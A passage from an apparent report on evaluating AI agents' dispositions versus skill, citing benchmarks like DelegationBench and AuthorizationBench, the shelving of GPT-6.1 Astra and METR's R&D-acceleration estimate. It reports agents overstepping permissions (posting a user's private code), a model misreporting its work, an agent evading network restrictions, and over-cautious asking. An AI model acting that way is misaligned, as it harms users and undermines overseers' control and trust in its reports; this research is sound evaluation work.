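People need to write the rubric, decide cases that no rule settles, and audit the judge. Suppose a judge passes 7,000 of an agent's 10,000 runs. Reviewers check 100 random passes and reject 10, then check 100 random fails and accept 20. The corrected estimate of good runs is 0.9 × 7,000 + 0.2 × 3,000 = 6,900, or 69%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Without the judge, checking 200 random runs would give a margin of about 6 points. The reviewers must repeat the audit for each agent.

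A random audit is a poor way to find rare but serious faults. If one run in 200 leaks private data, a random sample of 100 runs has about a 61% chance of containing no leaks. A judge can instead filter the runs, and people can review every one it flags. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of the runs it flagged would be faulty. Reviewers would need to read fewer than 8% of all runs, but they would never see the faults the judge missed.

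## Telling a system's dispositions from its skill

Suppose a reviewer finds in the record of a run that the agent restarted another team's job without asking. The agent may not have noticed whose job it was, which is a lack of skill that a developer could fix by labelling each job with its owner. Or it may have noticed and restarted the job anyway, which is a disposition that labels would not change.

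More skill is generally better, but the best amount of caution depends on the task. An agent that asks before every deletion may suit someone managing a hospital's records but would frustrate someone clearing out temporary files. An evaluator can therefore rank agents by skill, but has to judge a disposition such as caution by whether it falls within the range that suits the task.

### Character and human trait words

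*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) defines character as a set of stable behavioural dispositions that shape, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations involving choice, ambiguity or conflicting considerations. On this definition, an AI system's character belongs to the whole working system, including the model, its standing instructions and any filters on its output. Moving a model to a new harness may therefore change its character. A group of AIs that work together as one can also have a character.

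One objection to MacAskill and Davidson's definition of character is that it is too broad to be useful, since "values" or "goals" would do just as well. Another is that the usual examples, such as honesty and obedience, are human traits, and an AI system's behaviour may not divide into the same traits. MacAskill and Davidson do not assume that it does, and their definition would count an AI that rigidly followed a fixed set of rules as having a character.

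Trait words still create expectations. A manager who hears that a model is "cautious" with money may also expect it to be careful with other people's files, although training may have produced one habit without the other. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that applying human measures to AI can narrow researchers' perspective and suggest misleading causes. It is safer to treat a trait word as a label for a pattern of choices and then test how far the pattern extends.

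### From a one-sided curve to a two-sided one

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, predicts whether a test taker will pass a particular item. Its standard curve for skill is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test taker's skill, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply the curve rises. A test taker whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. With a slope of 1, two points more skill raises the chance to 88%, and two points less lowers it to 12%. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the skill and the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty.

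This curve never comes down again, so it cannot describe caution. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give each item two limits, *L* and *U*, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − L)) × σ(a′(U − θ))

Now θ is the agent's level of the disposition, and the range between *L* and *U* is the item's ideal band. If *U* is infinite, an agent can't have too much of the disposition, and the formula reduces to the skill curve.

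The constants *A* and *a*′ correct a fault in the plain product. With a slope of 1 and no correction, an agent in the exact middle of a band four points wide would have only a 78% chance of success, and in a band one point wide only 39%. But a narrow band should mean that few agents suit the item, not that even the best-suited agent will probably fail. With *r* as half the width of the band, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore set

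a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

These make the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band and about a half at each limit.

The example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is correct. An agent that is too risk-averse takes the certain $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. On a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion, the band runs from −3 to 1. Half its width is 2, so with a slope of 1, *a*′ is e^0.5, or about 1.65, and *A* is about 1.075. At θ = 1, the rising factor is almost 1 and the falling factor is σ(0) = 0.5, so the result is about 1.075 × 0.5 = 0.54. The table gives the results for other values of θ.

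| Aversion to risk (θ) | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the correct choice | 0.04 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

An agent with a value of 0 has no bias in either direction, so if it compares the averages, it should choose the $30 gamble every time. The formula gives it only a 90% chance of success, but gives a mildly risk-seeking agent a 100% chance, because the curve always peaks in the middle of the band. The curve is a convenient approximation, and small differences near its top mean little.

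### Estimating a disposition from answers

An agent that fails the risk item might be far too cautious or far too bold. One failure cannot show which, since the curve is equally low at 3 and at −5. An evaluator needs items with different bands, and then looks for the level of θ that makes the whole set of passes and failures most likely. This is maximum likelihood estimation. If *p* is the chance that the curve gives for an item, and *y* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the estimate is the θ that maximizes the sum over all items of

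y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Suppose the agent fails the risk item and passes a second item whose band runs from 1 to 5. At θ = −1, the agent can't fail the first item, so the likelihood of this result is 0. At θ = 1, the chance of passing each item is 0.54, so the likelihood is 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.25. At θ = 3, the likelihood is 0.96 × 1 = 0.96. At θ = −5, the likelihood is close to 0 because the agent would almost never pass the second item. The best estimate of θ is a little above 3, so this agent is very cautious.

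The method can fail when an agent makes the most biased choice on every item, because a still more extreme level fits its answers just as well. This probably happened with one estimate for OpenAI's o1, which was −13.7, plus or minus 393, on a scale from −3 to 3.

### What the experiments found

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four dispositions: a preference for red over blue, aversion to risk, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know. For each, they created about 250 multiple-choice items that take little skill to answer. One option appeals to an agent with too much of the disposition, another appeals to an agent with too little, and the third is a poor choice for any agent. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, used a written scale to assign each item its band.

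Twelve models then answered the items. They included open-weight models from six families as well as GPT-4o and o1, and none was a leading model by 2026. Each model answered without special instructions and under seven prompts that pushed it to a level between −3 and 3. If the measurement works, the estimated levels should rise with the prompted ones. The correlation between them was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and disposition. On extraversion, only four of the 12 models had a correlation that high, and one barely responded to the prompts.

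Without a prompt, the models differed considerably in risk aversion. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, which is close to reckless, and one version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.10. On the item with the $500 gamble, the curve gives Llama 3.2 a 63% chance of choosing correctly and the DeepSeek model slightly less than 50%. Their success rates would look similar, but they would make opposite mistakes.

Another experiment tested whether dispositions help to predict success on other tasks. It used 360 questions about passages of text, half of which could not be answered from the passage given. A model that always answers will fail on those questions, and one that is too reluctant to answer will fail on the rest. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues rated each question on 18 kinds of skill and knowledge it might require, and trained a statistical predictor to estimate from these ratings whether a given model would succeed.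 They then added a rating of how far the question depended on ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give answers beyond one's knowledge.

The predictor's AUROC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one that the model got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding the rating raised the average AUROC from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70, depending on how the models were prompted. Adding the other three dispositions brought no consistent further gain.

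The improvement on ordinary benchmarks was also small. On six of them, including law school and civil service entrance tests, adding ratings for three dispositions made no measurable difference when the predictor had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. On a benchmark left out of its training, the ratings raised its AUROC by 0.019 on average, with gains for ten of the 12 models. Given 1,000 pairs of one success and one failure, the predictor would rate the success as more likely to succeed in about 19 more pairs than it would without the ratings.

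Romero-Alvarado and colleagues conclude that dispositions estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on others. But the procedure they describe gives the predictor ratings of the questions as extra inputs, not the disposition estimated for each model. The improvement in prediction from adding these ratings shows that success depends partly on something other than the skills a question requires. A more direct test would use Llama 3.2's estimated disposition of −2.79 to predict which new items the model should fail, then compare those predictions with its actual answers.

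### Prompted shifts and easy items

A prompt that tells a model to be extremely averse to risk tests how well the model can follow that instruction, a skill that may be greater in stronger models. The high correlations show that scores change when behaviour changes, as they must on any useful scale, but not that a model's level without such a prompt is stable or has the same source as its behaviour under instruction. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had this problem with Llama 3.2, which stayed on the reluctant side of the ultracrepidarianism scale even when prompts pushed it the other way. They could not tell whether it resisted the prompts or was unable to follow them.

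Easy items keep evaluators from mistaking a lack of skill for a disposition. If a model cannot work out that a 50% chance of $30 is worth more on average than a certain $10, it may take the $10 and look cautious. But real decisions are rarely so easy. On a hard task, an agent may ask for help because it is cautious or because it is stuck, and a bank of easy items gives evaluators no practice in telling these apart. The items are also multiple choice, and a model that picks the careful option from a list may not act carefully when it has tools.

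### A battery of 28 dispositions

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 dispositions, including impatience for rewards, conformity and the need for power. They released a written scale for each and 8,376 items in total. GPT-4o wrote the items, each with an intended band. A newer model, GPT-5.1, then assigned each item a band without seeing the intended one. The two bands were identical for 30.5% of the items, and their lower and upper limits each differed by at most one level for 83.2%.

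These rates do not show that GPT-5.1 can distinguish a mild temptation from a strong one. The battery uses six intended bands in equal numbers. Three start at −3 and end at 0, 1 or 2, and the other three start at −2, −1 or 0 and end at 3. A rater that recognised only the direction in which an item tempts the agent could answer "−3 to 1" for one direction and "−1 to 3" for the other. It would match a third of the bands exactly and come within one level on the rest.

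Every intended band also extends to one end of the scale, so a single item can detect either too much or too little of a disposition, but not both. An evaluator can still find an agent's level by combining the two kinds of item. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that no one has independent knowledge of the right bands. One model wrote the items from the scales and another rated them with the same scales, so the comparison tests only whether the materials are consistent. Romero and colleagues leave the study of agents to later research, including whether a disposition stays stable over many turns.

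### Keeping the task the same and changing the permission

An evaluator can separate an agent's disposition from its skill by keeping the task equally difficult and varying the stakes or the agent's permissions. In the example of the crashing jobs, the fault, logs and tools would be the same in three versions. The engineer tells the agent that it may restart any job in the first version and only the engineer's own jobs in the second, and says nothing about restarts in the third. The faulty flag is equally hard to find each time, so differences in how the agent treats other teams' jobs cannot come from its skill at finding faults. An agent that restarts other teams' jobs in all three versions is ignoring its permissions, and one that stops to ask even in the first is too cautious.

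*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) applied this design to 156 short scenarios. Each gives the model an instruction, some background and one proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The benchmark separates asking for permission from requesting a fact because they need different fixes. An agent that asks "Which of the two reports do you mean?" is missing a fact, while one that asks "May I delete this permanently?" knows everything it needs but still needs permission.

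The scenarios include 48 matched pairs. The two versions in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleared from a folder. The agent would move a thumbnail image to the Trash in one version and delete it permanently in the other.

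Ten models judged every scenario five times. They chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not requested the action. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. "Caution" is therefore too coarse a description of the models' behavior. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, never changed its answers when only the stakes changed.

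It is hard to change only one feature at a time. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the action could succeed. Excluding those pairs reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's measured response to higher stakes from 42 points to 12 and raised Claude Opus 4.8's to 100.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Three computer science students also labelled the scenarios, and Pochampally compared the models' choices with their majority view. A model can differ from that view by acting when the students would not, or by holding back when they would act. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, can separate skill from disposition using the rates of these two errors. An agent that becomes more cautious makes fewer errors of the first kind but more of the second, while one that becomes better at telling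 the cases apart can make fewer of both.

Let *H* be the share of cases in which the model rightly holds back, and *F* the share in which it holds back needlessly. The theory converts each share into a distance *z* on the bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity behaves like a skill, because more of it is always better. The threshold is a disposition. A model with a threshold above zero leans towards acting, and one with a threshold below zero leans towards holding back. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published error rates.

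| Model | Acted when it should not | Held back when it should act | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% | 1.39 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The two Gemini models are equally good at judging when to act and differ only in how readily they act, though with 149 scenarios that difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-OSS-20B are about equally inclined to act, but GPT-OSS-20B is worse at judging when it should. Making GPT-OSS-20B more cautious would reduce how often it acts when it shouldn't, but increase how often it fails to act when it should.

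"Should" here means only the majority view of three students, who were unanimous on 79 of the 149 scenarios. In 12 scenarios, the user had not requested an action. The models almost always held back in these, but most of the students would have acted in eight of them. A model that treats the user's request as a hard limit loses points on those eight, though many users might prefer such a model.

Agreement can also come from the wording alone. Pochampally wrote a rule that looks for risky words and phrases about missing information, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs (19%), while the models responded to between 46% and 71% of them. The rule would therefore have a respectable sensitivity without responding to most of the features that should matter. Matched pairs can reveal this problem, but they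 test only whether a model reacts to a change, not whether its decision is right.

### From judging an action to taking one

A disposition should be stable, but some of these changed with the format of the question. When Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of acting varied by 52.5 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by only 4.2. A single score may therefore describe one model's disposition fairly well and another's poorly.

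All ten models also asked less often when they had to do the work themselves. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its runs with a question. Its judgements were the most cautious in the table above, so that table is a poor guide to how it acts.

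The cause is unclear because several things changed at once. As judges, the models saw the proposed action and a list of responses that mentioned permission. As agents, they had to devise the action themselves, and nothing mentioned permission. A model that fails to ask may never have considered asking, or it may have considered it and decided to go ahead. Pochampally suggests changing these features one at a time on the same scenarios.

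The three models that Pochampally tested seem able to follow explicit rules. When a written policy settled each case, each model averaged at least 97% accuracy across cases for acting and cases for asking. But a written policy removes much of what an evaluator wants to measure. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about prompts that list what an agent may do. With such a list, the agent only has to match its actions to the text, but users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. Good results with explicit rules and poor results without them suggest a problem with inference or disposition, but they cannot show which.

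### Overstepping while getting the work done

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when nothing prevents them from exceeding their permission. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases. In one, the user asks an agent to find out why a program will not compile and to consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but it also posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

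In every task, the agent can finish the work without overstepping, but the forbidden action remains technically possible. A simulated user answers any questions the agent asks. One judge model decides separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it took an action on the task's predefined list of forbidden actions. A person also checked 100 runs and agreed with the judge about overstepping in 97 of them.

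Four models ran in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks but overstepped at different rates. In one harness, with high reasoning effort, Sol overstepped in 10.5% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 26.6%. This is close to the comparison an evaluator wants, between models with equal skill and different behaviour. Completion and overstepping rates were uncorrelated across all 24 combinations of model, harness and effort, but a correlation would have been hard to detect because most completion rates were near 95%.

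Agents also overstepped in roughly a fifth of both failed and successful runs. As with the cheating in METR's tests, finishing a task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its limits. The rate also varied by harness. Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 18.9% in the third, as one would expect if character belongs to the system as a whole.

The overall rate of overstepping was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). If most overstepping came from hasty mistakes, more reasoning should have reduced it, so this result favours disposition as the explanation. The result is not conclusive, because a model that has misunderstood its permission may reason at length from that misunderstanding.

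Zhang and colleagues also used matched pairs. In 91 of them, the forbidden action would cause direct harm in one version but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, the pressure to overstep came from instructions an attacker had planted in one version and from ordinary circumstances in the other. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than in response to planted instructions (17.6%). Developers train models to resist attacks, which may be why models find it easier to refuse a planted instruction than a plausible next step that nobody authorized.

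Agents that asked the user something before they finished overstepped in 14.0% of runs, and the others in 21.6%. Asking may not be the cause, since an agent that tends to ask may also be more careful. The simulated user also rejected every proposal to overstep, and real people are less strict. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let people set rules for an agent in advance. Participants mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time, and then approved many actions beyond their original request. How well an agent's habit of asking protects its user therefore depends partly on how carefully the user answers.

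AuthorizationBench does not penalize unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked about every step would score very well. Claude Sonnet 5 asked before finishing in 45.6% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%, but the results do not show how many of those questions were needed. To test whether an agent asks too often as well as too rarely, an evaluator would have to add tasks in which the user has already given permission and count the needless questions.

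### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model tended to behave, though it was otherwise ready for release. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. But it was worse at staying within the limits users had set. It sometimes continued without asking for permission, and it used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

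Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model did not always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and how it communicated its work. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models days before it shelved the release because an agent had evaded network restrictions, but that incident involved a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

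Persistence fits the two-sided curve well. An agent with too little gives up at the first obstacle, and one with too much treats a missing permission as another obstacle to get around. The same disposition may do more damage in a more capable agent, which can find more ways around the missing permission. Accurate reporting fits the curve less well, because a report to a user can't be too truthful. Its curve therefore has the same shape as the curve for a skill, even though a model that misreports its work may know what it did. This means the shape of the curve alone can't show whether a failure comes from disposition or lack of skill.

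Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through difficulties. This holds for a model whose ability to recognise when it has permission is fixed, because changing its threshold for acting reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A model that was better at recognising permission could persist when it had it and stop when it did not. The press accounts give no error rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had become worse at recognising its limits or only more willing to act. Testing it and its predecessor on the same tasks, with permission given in half of them and withheld in the rest, would distinguish between these explanations.

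## Whether judgement now limits performance

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. That decision does not show whether agents would also get more work done if they planned and judged better, or whether they mostly need more knowledge and fewer execution errors.

Almost everything an agent does affects its results a little, so planning or judgement limits performance only if improving it alone would raise results substantially. The most direct test is an experiment that makes only that improvement and measures the change in results. Researchers can also check whether planning and judgement scores predict an agent's results better than a measure of its general skill does. They can also look for a lag, in which agents get much better at carrying out work while people still have to decide what the work should be. A lag is weaker evidence than an experiment, because an ability can be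 far behind others without limiting results.

### Better ideas for the same worker

In the cleanest experiment, the evaluator divides an agent into a planner, which decides what to try, and an executor, which tries it. The evaluator then replaces the planner and keeps the same executor. The result may depend on how good the executor is, as these invented success rates illustrate.

| | Weak planner | Strong planner |
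|---|---|---|
| Weak executor | 20% | 25% |
| Strong executor | 50% | 70% |

The strong planner adds 5 points with the weak executor and 20 with the strong one. An experiment with an old executor can therefore show little gain from better planning, and that result may be out of date a year later.

*MLRC-Bench* (2025) tested a GPT-4o agent on machine-learning research problems and gave it ideas from two outside sources. The first was an ideation agent, built on OpenAI's o1, that arranges earlier papers into chains and extends them. The second was human ideas, taken from leading papers and the reports of top competition entrants. Neither source consistently improved the agent's results. The human ideas had already worked for the people who had them, so the likeliest explanation is that GPT-4o could not carry them out. Repeating the experiment with a current model in place of GPT-4o would show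 whether that has changed.

A newer experiment, in *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), did find a gain. One model (the implementer) did the work and could ask another (the ideator) for ideas. The pair attempted 51 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, with at most 50 steps and one hour per task. A score of 0 matches the worst human entry and 100 matches the best. If the worst entrant classified 50% of images correctly and the best 90%, an agent that classified 80% correctly would score 75.

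The ideator was Qwen3-8B, tested before and after reinforcement learning had trained it to give better ideas. The study's score based on the average of three attempts rose from 53.2 to 58.4, and the score based on the best of three rose from 56.6 to 63.1. Because only the ideator changed, these gains are relevant evidence that judgement limits performance, but they are not strong evidence. If the gain varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, its margin of error would be about 5.5 points, slightly more than the 5.2-point gain in the average. The training may also have taught the ideator which techniques tend to win such competitions, which is knowledge rather than judgement.

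The same trained ideator scored only 29.8 with what appears to be a weaker implementer. If so, changing the implementer made a difference of nearly 29 points, while improving the ideator made a difference of about 5. The two changes are not equal in size, since one replaces a whole model and the other only trains a small one further. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that execution had stopped mattering.

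The plan revisions that Sun and colleagues tested also raised results in every comparison, but their critic had seen the hidden answers.

### More varied ideas

In a November 2025 study on MLE-bench, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed how varied an agent's ideas were instead of who supplied them. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its research performance.

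Variety might help an agent find an idea that works. If each idea has a 20% chance of working, an agent that tries five unrelated ideas has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). If the five ideas are variations on a single one, and all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 20%.

But in this calculation the agent tries all five ideas and keeps the one with the highest score, so it does not need to judge beforehand which is best. Variety is useful here because testing an idea takes few resources and gives a clear score. The diversity result therefore suggests that the choice of what to try matters, but it is poor evidence that agents need better judgement about which ideas will work.

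Two studies named *FML-bench*, from successive versions of the same benchmark, reached different conclusions about the diversity of agents' ideas. *FML-bench* (2025) compared research agents running on the same language model. TheAIScientist and AIDE had more diverse ideas than Claude Code and performed better overall. When the study kept the agent the same and changed the model, diversity was no longer decisive, and results also depended on how well each model reasoned and wrote code.

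*FML-bench* (2026) made a more controlled comparison by running six agents on 18 research tasks in ten fields, all with the same software for carrying out their ideas. It measured twelve aspects of how the agents searched. Neither diversity nor the cost of computation was significantly associated with final performance. Agents did better when they explored in a consistent direction and when they converged early. The link with early convergence may be partly circular, because an agent that finds a good solution in its first few steps already has most of its final score.

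The 2026 study also found that the best strategy depends on the task. Greedy search, which keeps improving the best solution so far, tended to do better where improvements were plentiful, while broader search tended to do better where they were rare. This may explain why diversity helps in some experiments and not others. It also suggests that being able to recognise the kind of task is more useful than diversity. None of the six agents' strategies tests that skill, and *FML-bench* proposes, as a next step, agents that switch strategy during a run.

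*Ground, Iterate, Trace* reports that The AI Scientist's idea generator, running on GPT-5.4, produced some of the most feasible proposals in the study but the least original ones. The paper's own system, which builds proposals by editing a graph of concepts from earlier research, won head-to-head comparisons more often than the other AI methods on both of the study's benchmarks for execution. This is further evidence that the choice of idea affects results, though a win rate doesn't measure how much better one proposal is than another.

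### Prediction beyond general skill

Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so a judgement score will almost certainly correlate with success on long tasks even if judgement contributes nothing of its own. To correct for this, an evaluator can compare the judgement score with a general capability index. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

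The partial correlation is the correlation between judgement and success that remains after removing what the index explains. If *j* is judgement, *s* is success and *g* is general capability, it is

r(js, given g) = (r_js − r_gs × r_gj) / √((1 − r_gs²)(1 − r_gj²))

Suppose judgement scores have a correlation of 0.80 with success, and the index has a correlation of 0.90 with success and 0.85 with judgement. The partial correlation between judgement and success, controlling for the index, is then (0.80 − 0.765) / 0.23, or about 0.15. The index alone explains 81% of the variation in success, and adding the judgement score raises this to 81.4%. An evaluator who already had the index could predict success almost no better by also testing judgement.

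Small samples make this hard to measure, because many tests of planning and judgement compare about a dozen models. With 12 models, a partial correlation below about 0.6 could plausibly be due to chance, so a study of that size would miss a modest but real contribution. Testing each model with several harnesses would help, because an agent's planning can then vary while the model's general capability stays the same.

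The controlled comparison in *FML-bench* comes close to this design, and it finds that how agents search is associated with their results. However, it tests twelve measures on only six agents. If none of the measures had a real effect and each had an independent 5% chance of appearing significant, at least one would appear significant 46% of the time, unless the analysis corrected for the number of tests.

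The remaining evidence is slight. Ratings of dispositions only slightly improved Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' predictions of which questions a model would get right. When asked for its own judgement in TASTE, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the experts about as often as the strongest models did. That could mean that research taste is separate from general skill, or that 92 pairs are too few to rank the models. No one can yet say with confidence that a judgement score adds anything to an index like the ECI. The tests that might show it are new, small and noisy, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean that judgement has no separate effect.

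### What the companies report

The case for a lag in judgement rests mainly on data from companies that use agents to develop their own models. These companies can observe thousands of real research sessions, but they are measuring their own products. All the Anthropic and OpenAI figures in this part come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic tests each new model's execution by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading much into the figure of 52, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The figure measures the speedup of the code, not how fast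 Claude does research. The comparisons between models and with the person are more informative.

This task requires very little judgement about goals, because someone else has chosen the objective and the agent can time the code after every change to see whether it has improved.

Anthropic also divides its engineers' sessions with Claude into four levels of difficulty. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counts a session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The rate could also rise because engineers choose different problems or check the work less closely.

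If the increase is real, it counts against a simple version of the claim that judgement lags, because an agent solving an open-ended problem needs judgement to choose its method and to recognise when an approach is failing. Anthropic still reports large gaps in a narrower kind of judgement, Claude's choice of goals in engineering and research, but gives no figures for them.

One of Anthropic's research projects shows that in April 2026 an agent could be excellent at raising a score while leaving someone else to decide whether it was the right score. The project tested how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work,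 using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

OpenAI's data suggest that people are still involved at an earlier stage too. Among the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, more than half needed human intervention. If that was still true in October 2026, when agents succeeded on 35% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 18% alone. But a researcher might intervene to approve a purchase of computing time, supply a password or provide information that isn't in any file, rather than to correct bad judgement.

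These figures have no common scale, so comparing a 52-fold speedup in code with a 13-point gain in the replay test cannot show that execution improved more than judgement. The best common reference is a skilled person. The newest models perform far better than one on the optimization task, but appear to be worse at choosing between research proposals. That difference in level is the strongest evidence that judgement lags behind execution, but it doesn't show which ability is improving faster.

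### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

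METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the finding that scores on this index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change.

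Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when every developer's models were included. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up.

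Anthropic told METR that the acceleration in research came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and less from agents working alone. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. People were therefore still supplying much of the judgement while the pace doubled. Faster execution was enough to speed up research considerably, but nobody has observed what would happen if agents also chose the goals.

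The doubling also applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a judge model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledged it might be overstating the acceleration if progress on "messy" tasks has been slower. Messy tasks demand the most judgement, so an index built from gradable tasks could double its rate of growth while research taste hardly improved.

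METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. Thezvi takes this to mean that there is no clear bottleneck. METR is more cautious because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in its current view. METR does not name human judgement as a possible bottleneck, but a shortage of it would presumably slow progress on algorithms.

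The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI helps it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

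### Amdahl's law

Even if agents do most of a job very quickly, the part that people do at their old speed limits the total gain. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, expresses this as

total speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

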